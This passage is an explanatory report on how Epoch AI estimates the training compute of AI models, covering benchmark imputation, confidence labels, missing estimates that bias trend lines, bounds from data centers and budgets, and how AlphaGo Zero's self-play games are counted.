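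OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about most of their recent models for either calculation. They do publish benchmark scores, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Benchmark imputation uses this relationship to estimate a model's training compute from its scores.

Staff first collect scores on many tests for models whose compute they know. For each test, they fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, of score against the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI had found in an earlier study that such curves predict overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two broad language tests, fairly well. A simple version of the curve is

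s = f + (1 − f) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score, x is log₁₀ C, f is the score from random guessing, m is the midpoint of the curve and k is its steepness. Solving for x gives

x = m + (1/k) × ln((s − f) ÷ (1 − s))

so a score on the test translates into an amount of compute. Staff do this for every test on which the unknown model has a score and take the median.

Suppose f is 0.25, m is 24 and k is 1.5. The estimated training compute is then about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that scores 70% and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one that scores 90%. A score two points higher would raise the first estimate by 19% and the second by 48%, because the curve flattens towards the top. Scores on tests that the best models have nearly mastered are therefore a poor guide to those models' training compute.

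When a model's training compute is estimated from its benchmark scores, a small difference in score can change the estimate a lot. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, if a model scores five points higher for reasons unrelated to compute, the estimate will be about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

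To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, estimated them from their scores and compared the results:

| Left out | Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| One model | Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| One model | Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
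| One model | Llama 3-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| All Llama 3 models | Smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| All Llama 3 models | Middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| All Llama 3 models | Largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high. Those for Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model put both models above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when their actual compute was below it. The estimate for Llama 3-405B went from too low to too high when the smaller Llama 3 models were also excluded from the comparison set, so the result depends partly on which other models are available.

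The models in this test also have openly available weights and come from Meta and two Chinese developers. Epoch AI mostly uses imputation for closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and nobody outside those companies can check whether the error is similar for their models.

Staff combine the scores with any other available evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives a rough check on the imputed estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI used a similar statement about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The entry for that model, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

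### Why scores can misstate compute

Imputation attributes all differences in score to differences in compute, but better algorithms, cleaner data or more careful fine-tuning also raise scores. If a model needs only a third as much compute as the comparison models to reach the same score, the imputed estimate will be about three times its actual compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much this efficiency varies. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. They converted the effects of release period and developer into equivalent amounts of compute. A model from the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much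 compute to reach the same score as one from the last period, which began in July 2024. Small developers would have needed 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek to reach the same score, and about 60 times as much as Microsoft.

Models still differed widely in compute efficiency after allowing for date and developer. Among models from the ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, so a factor of 41 adds about 1.27. Two models with the same developer, period and compute might therefore score 50% and 78%.

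For ordinary cases, the 2.2x error from leaving models out is a better guide to the accuracy of imputed values than the 41x spread. The spread comes from a single test and includes many small or specialized models, while Epoch AI takes the median over several tests and compares mostly large general-purpose models. The spread does show how far off the method could be for an unusual model, and it's hard to tell which models are unusual without the developer's help.

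A model can be unusual because it was distilled, meaning that the developer used a larger model to teach it, for example by having the larger model write its training data. Its scores then partly reflect the larger model's training, so imputation adds an unknown share of the larger model's compute to the estimate. Whether that compute should count is a matter of definition. Amodei also wrote that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which removes this source of error for that entry.

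Epoch AI tried to reduce the bias from newer algorithms by limiting the comparison set. When it estimated the leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models that scored at least as well as the Llama 3 trend line predicted for their compute. Including older models, which needed more compute for the same score, would have shifted the curves towards higher compute and inflated the compute estimates for newer models. The restriction can't remove the bias for a model that is more efficient than the comparison set, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was still 4.6 times too high.

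Epoch AI also didn't use imputation for some models. It left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others, so algorithmic progress would probably have inflated the estimate. It left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because they use extra compute while answering questions, which raises their scores without additional training compute.

For reasoning models, estimating training compute from benchmark scores could put models in the wrong order. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute (the compute for the initial training on large amounts of data). GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, but very likely used less training compute, so ranking the two models' compute by their scores on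 those tasks would probably have put them in the wrong order.

The imputed value for GPT-4.5, by contrast, is probably too low. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The low ends of both ranges with 30% utilization give 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high ends with 50% give 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The imputed value is below that whole range. This fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient among OpenAI's models.

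Imputed compute values also can't be used to study how compute affects scores, because they are calculated from an assumed relationship between the two. Suppose compute explains 60% of the variation in scores among models with independent estimates. A researcher then adds an equal number of imputed models with the same spread of scores, all of which lie exactly on the fitted curve. The unexplained share falls from 40% to 20%, so compute appears to explain 80% of the variation, even though the added models contain no new evidence about the relationship. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude imputed values from such studies, which they can do using the database's field for estimation method.

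### Confidence labels and GPT-4

Each entry in the database can carry a label for how precise it is. Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined the labels as 90% intervals:

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3x either way (0.5 OOM) | Reported figures, or a hardware estimate that only lacks the utilization |
| Likely | Within 10x either way (1 OOM) | Some further detail missing, such as the number format |
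| Speculative | Within about 31x either way (1.5 OOM) | Plausible ranges for unreported time and hardware |

The interval for a "Likely" entry covers a factor of 100 from end to end, and a "Speculative" entry's covers a factor of 1,000. The label describes the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label indicates. Epoch AI marks speculative entries on its graphs with a small question mark, but a table of compute figures copied from the database has no such warning unless its author adds one.

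Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, and the figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The entry lists 25,000 A100 chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. Running at peak speed for that long, the chips would perform 6.1–6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the entry implies a utilization of 31–35%, near the bottom of the usual range.

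The notes on the entry give a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4's compute. Both ends are within a factor of 2.6 of the estimate, which is narrow enough for the "Confident" label. The "Speculative" label would allow anything from about 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶. The narrower interval seems reasonable if the leaks are broadly right, and the "Speculative" label allows for the possibility that they aren't.

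Some of Epoch AI's other estimates depend on its estimate for GPT-4. Inflection AI said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised its estimate to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount used to train Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-2, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also relies partly on xAI's comparison with GPT-4. If OpenAI published a figure for GPT-4, Epoch AI might have to revise all three estimates.

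### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

The training compute estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, is 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on both hardware details and benchmark scores. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* describe the hardware inputs as "guesstimates". According to Epoch AI, Google trained the model on more chips than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B but didn't report precise details. The estimate uses a figure of 57,000 fourth-generation TPUs, which comes from an industry newsletter's account of 14 groups of 4,096 chips.

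A commenter on an online forum went through the calculation Epoch AI had published. Each chip has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40% utilization, 57,000 of them perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. A news report had given a figure of 77,000 chips, which would perform 2.2 × 10²⁵. The total then depends mostly on how long training took, which Google hadn't disclosed either.

The commenter found that Epoch AI's description of its calculation gave a duration of three to six months, but the code used one to six months. Changing the code's range to match the description raised the hardware estimate from 6 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This change moves the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale from about 2.4 months to about 4.2, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

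The commenter also thought Epoch AI's assumed utilization of 40–60% was too high, which would make the estimate too large. The commenter also used a chart from the same newsletter that put the model at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies roughly four months of training on 57,000 chips. Four months on 77,000 chips would give about 9 × 10²⁵. The commenter settled on 8 × 10²⁵, 60% more than the database entry.

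These figures are too close together to rule any of them out, since the entry's "Speculative" label covers everything from about 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The commenter's strongest point is that the description and its code give different ranges for the duration, which is an error whichever range is right. The entry also appears to have changed before the discussion. The commenter noted that the background text of a forecasting question had put Epoch AI's estimate at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2024, almost twice the later figure.

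## When the largest models have no estimate

Even a speculative estimate, such as the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, adds a point to a trend line, while a model with no estimate has no effect on it. In late November 2026, Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. It had parameter counts for 64% of the models, but the number of chips for only 23% and the training time for only 15%.

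Missing estimates bias a trend's slope when the developers of the largest models grow more secretive over time. The fitted line then starts among the largest models and ends below them, so its slope is too low. For example, OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 in 2020 for anyone to work out its training compute, but it has never published the compute or even the size of GPT-4. If half the models on a list were instead missing at random, the interval around the slope would widen, but the slope would be as likely to rise as to fall.

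### Who is missing at the recent end

Epoch AI's page on the trend since 2010 lists every notable model that has a compute value. It has 17 models from March 2025 to its last entry in September 2025. Ten come from Chinese and South Korean developers, three are versions of Meta's Llama 4, and two are OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. The other two are a Google model for earth science and xAI's Grok 4. The list has no Anthropic models from those months. GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 all came out in that period, but none of them is on the list.

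The median of the 17 models used 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of what GPT-4 used two years earlier. The list of notable models has always included many small ones, but for 2023 and 2024 it also includes the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For most of 2025, the largest models on the list come from xAI and Meta.

Epoch AI aims to add major models to its list within two weeks of their release, but a model can be listed without a compute estimate. The charts and the regression leave out such models. The page on the trend states the assumption that the compute estimates are unbiased, but this covers only errors in the listed values, not bias from leaving models out.

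Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) tried to estimate the effect of the gaps. Of the 70 notable models in 2023 with their own training run, 44 had a compute value. Including the others would raise the projected number of notable models from 61 to 88 in 2025 and from 140 to 155 in 2030. Epoch AI considered this change small compared with the differences between its AI investment scenarios. But the check changes only the number of models. The projection then distributes them across compute levels according to the historical pattern, so it can't show what happens if the missing models are mostly the largest.

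The same report assumed that the public generally knows about the largest models of any period, even if smaller ones go unnoticed. That was more plausible in May 2025 than it is now. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic published a chart of its models' progress in December 2026, ending with three models it had not released, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. No public database can list such models until their developer mentions them, and the chart gives no compute figures.

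### The largest known run

In September 2026 Epoch AI still gave Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Here is how Epoch AI has handled some of the models that might compete with it:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative | Larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and possibly on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 |
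| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵, speculative | Possibly scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| GPT-4.1 | No value, but over 10²⁵ | Better performance than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's growing supply of chips |
| o1 and o3 | No value, but over 10²⁵ | Probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No value, but over 10²⁵ | Probably built on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro |
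| GPT-5 | No value, but very likely below GPT-4.5 | An analysis of OpenAI's priorities and constraints |

Every row except GPT-5 comes from Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The eight models on that list without a value are all from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI has a lower bound for each of them, which is useful for counting models above a threshold. But an ordinary regression can't use a lower bound in place of a value, so it leaves out the information that these models are large.

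The two Claude 4 values are educated guesses. Staff thought Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and chose a figure near the top of that range. Neither model appears in the table of notable models with compute values.

That table also has no figures for later models such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable, but it stops in September 2025, so Epoch AI may not have updated it. The September 2026 statement about Grok 4 is better evidence, because any estimate above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have displaced Grok 4. That statement may also lag behind the data, since it appears in a summary that describes a database of "3,200+" systems, and the documentation listed 3,731 two months later.

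The November 2026 dashboard may have a similar lag. Epoch AI reports there that the trend among the top five language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x/year, that rise takes 5.7 years, so a trend starting in January 2020 would reach it in September 2025. By November 2026, the trend would have risen by a factor of about 60,000.

Fourteen months without a new compute record is not unusual. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 held the record for more than 14 months before AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo used about 20% more compute. Gemini 1.0 Ultra also held it for 14 months, until Grok 3 used seven times as much, which is the increase expected over that time at 5x/year. Anyone who had declared the trend over in January 2025 would have been wrong within weeks. At the same growth rate, a training run on trend in September 2026 would have used about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

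### Three explanations for a flat edge

When the recent end of the graph stops rising, the largest training runs may have stopped growing. Developers may also have trained larger models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate. Or they may have used their additional compute for something other than a bigger initial training run, such as reinforcement learning (training on the results of the model's own attempts at tasks), experiments, or inference (running finished models).

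The best-documented case is GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI found that it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The tenfold saving in pre-training from reasoning techniques therefore applied to nearly the whole cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, with post-training costing $2 million in each case.

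OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for experiments at that scale, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner. This is an inference from outside the company, but it explains why the final training run could shrink while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

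A shift to reinforcement learning can hold down the size of training runs only temporarily. Tripling post-training adds 2% to a run when post-training is 1% as large as pre-training, but doubles the run when the two are equal. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training to the same size in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

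There is now some direct evidence that training runs at one company, Anthropic, stayed small. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

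The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning therefore can't explain why those models fall so far below a trend that had reached 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Moving compute to experiments or inference could still explain the gap.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, pointed out in the same discussion that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement is also weak evidence about other companies. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but, as IT之家 reported, doesn't have their figures.

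If each company published the total compute used for its largest model, readers could tell whether there are bigger runs without estimates. To see where the rest of the compute went, they would also need a breakdown of each developer's chip use across pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own metrics.

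Developers have also begun to publish pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, followed in December. As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss fell over time at both companies, so pre-training was still producing better models. But loss has the same weakness as test scores for inferring compute, because better algorithms and data also improve it.

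So far, the evidence supports different explanations for different companies. OpenAI probably moved compute from pre-training to post-training and experiments in 2025. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were smaller than expected from the trend. Neither finding rules out a larger training run at either company, or at Google or xAI.

### Bounds from data centers and budgets

Without a disclosure, researchers can still ask how large a hidden run could have been. The calculation is the hardware method from before, with the capacity of a whole data center in place of the chips that a developer reports. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If all of it worked on a single model for 100 days at 40% utilization, the total would be

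(1.5 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) = 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is ten times the estimate for Grok 4. At the same rate, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days. By the end of 2026, at least, a lack of chips therefore can't explain why the record has no larger run.

The result is an estimate of the most training compute one data center could have supplied, and it's a poor guide to how much any developer used. Companies also use their data centers to serve customers and run experiments, which can leave a small share for any one training run. On the other hand, a developer could exceed the ceiling by training for longer or by connecting several sites. The calculation also uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers, and most chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. In the LessWrong discussion, Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

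The ceiling also depends on the date, since a data center can't have trained a model that came out before it opened. In its September 2026 summary, Epoch AI named a different site as the largest, an Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. With that figure, the 100-day ceiling is 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is double the ceiling based on what Epoch AI published two months earlier, because of new construction, new information or both.

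Budgets give an even looser bound. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. OpenAI's projected $9 billion of research and development compute for 2025 would have paid for 18 runs of that size, or a single run of about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the same price. OpenAI clearly didn't spend it all on one model, but we can't tell from the budget alone whether its largest run took 2% of the money or 20%. The budget is also an estimate, based on press reports of OpenAI's projections.

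Epoch AI now has a dataset of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use, with 90% intervals. This is a better starting point than the capacity of one site because it includes compute that a company rents from others. But estimating a company's largest run from its total still requires knowing how the company divides its chips.

Chip supply limits how long the trend can continue. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x/year, half the rate of frontier training compute. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of new computing power would double every year. A run that used the equivalent of 3% of a year's new supply would need 96% of it five years later. The trend has to slow before then, so a flatter recent trend would not be surprising, but these growth rates aren't enough to determine when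 the slowdown will start.

### How a disclosure changes the past

When a developer releases information about a model, the trend changes at the model's release date. Claude 3 is an early example. Epoch AI's 2024 data page *Large-Scale AI Models* named it and Sora, OpenAI's video model, as notable models missing from any list restricted to known training compute. Epoch AI listed such models as "unconfirmed". It later imputed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus from test scores, which added the model to the trend at March 2024, but Sora still has no estimate.

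McCandlish's statement led to revisions within a day. Nesov had guessed that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That matches a model that applies 650 billion parameters to each token and trains on 120 tokens per parameter:

6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (120 × 6.5 × 10¹¹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In the LessWrong discussion, Nesov lowered the parameter count to about 450 billion and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter. The same formula then gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the first figure. He had worked out the size of the models partly from Anthropic's prices, so he also had to lower his assumption about how efficiently its chips serve customers. He changed these three inputs because of one upper limit that McCandlish had given for an unnamed majority of models, more than a year after Anthropic had begun releasing the models he was estimating. Nesov's figures are private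 guesses, but Epoch AI would face the same choices if it revisited its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4.

When only the five largest models at the time of release count as frontier, new information about one model can also remove another from the list. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in June 2024. Four earlier models in Epoch AI's table (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4o) had used more, so Nemotron-4 ranked fifth. The table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure imputed from its test scores. If Google revealed that the true figure was 2 × 10²⁵, well within the usual error of imputation, Nemotron-4 would drop to sixth and lose its frontier label, even though Nvidia's own disclosure would be as accurate as before.

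Losing one model from the middle of the range hardly changes the slope. A new model at the recent end can change it a lot, and the direction depends on which developer speaks first. The five language models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 that illustrated the log-linear fit gave 4.4x/year. Suppose a developer then reveals the compute of a model from late May 2026:

| Training compute of the sixth model | Fitted slope | Growth rate |
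|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.49 OOM/year | 3.1x/year |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.65 OOM/year | 4.4x/year |

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would make the top five in 2026, possibly only because many larger models are missing from Epoch AI's table. Only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are listed with more compute. If companies disclose their moderate runs but not their largest, the moderate ones will count as frontier models and lower the estimated growth rate. If two larger runs from before May 2026 were disclosed later, the 10²⁶ FLOP model would drop out of the top five and the estimate would rise again. Both changes would revise the estimate for the same years, even though actual growth in those years had not changed.

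### One missing model in a measure of efficiency

Missing values also distort measures that use training compute as an input. A forum analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it fitted a line through the first model to reach that level and every later one that did so with less compute than any before. It estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or about 60 a year, depending on how it averaged the levels.

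The result was far more extreme at one level, an index score of 45, where the fitted line fell by 4.48 OOM a year, a factor of about 30,000. The line starts with Grok 3 in February 2025 because that was the first model at this level with a reliable enough compute estimate. The analysis's author acknowledged that OpenAI's o1 would have come first and had plausibly used less compute. If so, Grok 3 would not have set an efficiency record, and the line would have been less steep.

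A rough calculation shows how much one missing model could matter. The line falls 4.48 OOM a year, from Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ by September 2025. If the line had instead started with o1 in December 2024 at, say, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to fall only 2.2 OOM a year, or a factor of about 150, to reach the same end point. Including o1, which the analysis had to leave out, would therefore make the annual factor about 200 times smaller.

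The overall result is more robust than the result at that one level. A critic argued that the findings depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x a year and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the objection. But this only tests the influence of models that have a training compute estimate. Testing the influence of o1 would have required assigning it a training compute figure, which the author decided was beyond the scope of the project.

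## What counts as training compute

DeepMind published enough about AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go in 2017, for outsiders to calculate its training compute, but the published figures differ by a factor of about 300. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that growth in the largest training runs had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary, Lyzhov found that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³, a ratio of about 480.

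The lower figure for AlphaGo Zero is 2.5 orders of magnitude below the higher one. Epoch AI's loosest confidence label, "Speculative", allows for an error of only 1.5 orders of magnitude either way. A different definition of training can explain a gap this large, but a wrong guess about chips or utilization is unlikely to.

### The two costs of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. Before each move, it searched ahead by running many simulations, and each simulation typically passed one new board position through its neural network. DeepMind stored the positions from these games and used them to train the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. Training therefore used compute both to play the games and to update the network.

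Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the details needed to calculate the cost of the updates. The final network had 40 residual blocks, and DeepMind trained it on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Each block has two convolutional layers, and each layer applies 256 filters, 3 × 3 in size and 256 channels deep, at all 361 points of the board. One layer takes

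2 × 3² × 256 × 256 × 361 = 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP

for each position, so the 80 layers take 3.4 × 10¹⁰. An update needs a forward and a backward pass, which together cost three times as much, or about 1.02 × 10¹¹ FLOP. For the whole run, the updates come to

(3.1 × 10⁶) × 2,048 × (1.02 × 10¹¹) = 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is exactly Epoch AI's current figure. The match strongly suggests that the entry counts the updates and leaves out the games, although this is an inference from the arithmetic, not Epoch AI's explanation. It also suggests that whoever calculated the entry used the correct formula for convolutional layers, because the faulty one in the documentation would have given a result 40 times as high.

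The games cost far more. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million of them in its final run. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a discussion on a mailing list for Go programmers, assumed about 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues report 1,600 simulations for an earlier run with a smaller network, so using that number for the final run is also an assumption. At one forward pass per simulation, the games took

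(2.9 × 10⁷) × 200 × 1,600 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 490 times as much as the updates.

Pascutto rebuilt the network and timed it on a consumer graphics card. Each move took 9.3 seconds, so playing all the games on one card would have taken about 1,700 years. He left out the time spent updating the network because the updates could run in parallel and needed much less hardware. By the estimates in that discussion, DeepMind used over 1,500 TPUs to play the games and 64 GPUs to update the network.

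| What the figure covers | AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | GPT-3 ÷ AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 480 |
| Figure implied by the 2021 comparison | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.5 |
| Updates and games, as calculated above | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 |

The 2021 figure can't be for the updates alone. It is about two-thirds of the calculated total, and slightly shorter games or searches could explain the difference.

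### Whether the games should count

The best argument for including the self-play games is that AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without them. They also account for nearly all of what DeepMind spent. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, the updates to AlphaGo Zero's network would have cost about $10,000. Counting only the updates would badly mislead anyone using the trend to forecast budgets or chip demand.

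The argument for leaving the games out is that they are training data, and trackers don't count the work of producing other models' training data. AlexNet's figure covers training on photographs that people had already taken and labeled. If DeepMind had trained the same network on the same number of positions from human games, its compute would have been 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP under either definition. Counting only updates therefore makes it easier to compare how much training different networks received.

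Both definitions are defensible, but they lead to different trends after 2017. Lyzhov found that the compute of the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. By that estimate, a model would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on OpenAI's trend.

With the current entries, growth no longer appears to stall. AlphaGo Zero is no longer the largest model of its time, because GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, used ten times as much compute. From GNMT to GPT-3, compute grew 47-fold in 44 months, doubling every 7.9 months. That is still much slower than OpenAI's 3.4 months, so the conclusion that the 2018 trend had broken still holds. But the claim that growth had almost stopped depends on counting the compute used for self-play games.

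AlphaGo Zero also only just remains a frontier model. By the table's figures, it ranked fifth at its release, behind an image model called JFT, a Google project that searched for network designs, GNMT and AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Lee was the earlier version that AlphaGo Zero beat by 100 games to 0.

### OpenAI's headline with current entries

OpenAI gave its 2018 analysis the headline "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero: 300,000x increase in compute". Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for AlexNet by 300,000 gives 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so OpenAI must have included the games. With the current entries, the increase between the same two systems is only about 1,400-fold:

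| From AlexNet to | Increase | Time between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's headline | 300,000x | 60.6 months | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, current entry | 1,400x | 60.6 months | 5.8 months |
| GNMT, current entry | 14,000x | 47.9 months | 3.5 months |

If OpenAI had calculated its headline increase from today's entries, it would probably have used GNMT, the largest of the systems it covered by those figures. The increase would have been a twentieth of the published one, but the doubling time would have been almost the same because GNMT came out a year earlier than the system OpenAI used.

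The result for GNMT also depends on what counts as the model. OpenAI calculated about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP from the hardware and training time. It then multiplied this by about 32 because Google's production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten. Epoch AI's entry, 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, matches that adjusted figure. Without the multiplier, the increase from AlexNet to GNMT is about 450-fold and the doubling time is 5.4 months.

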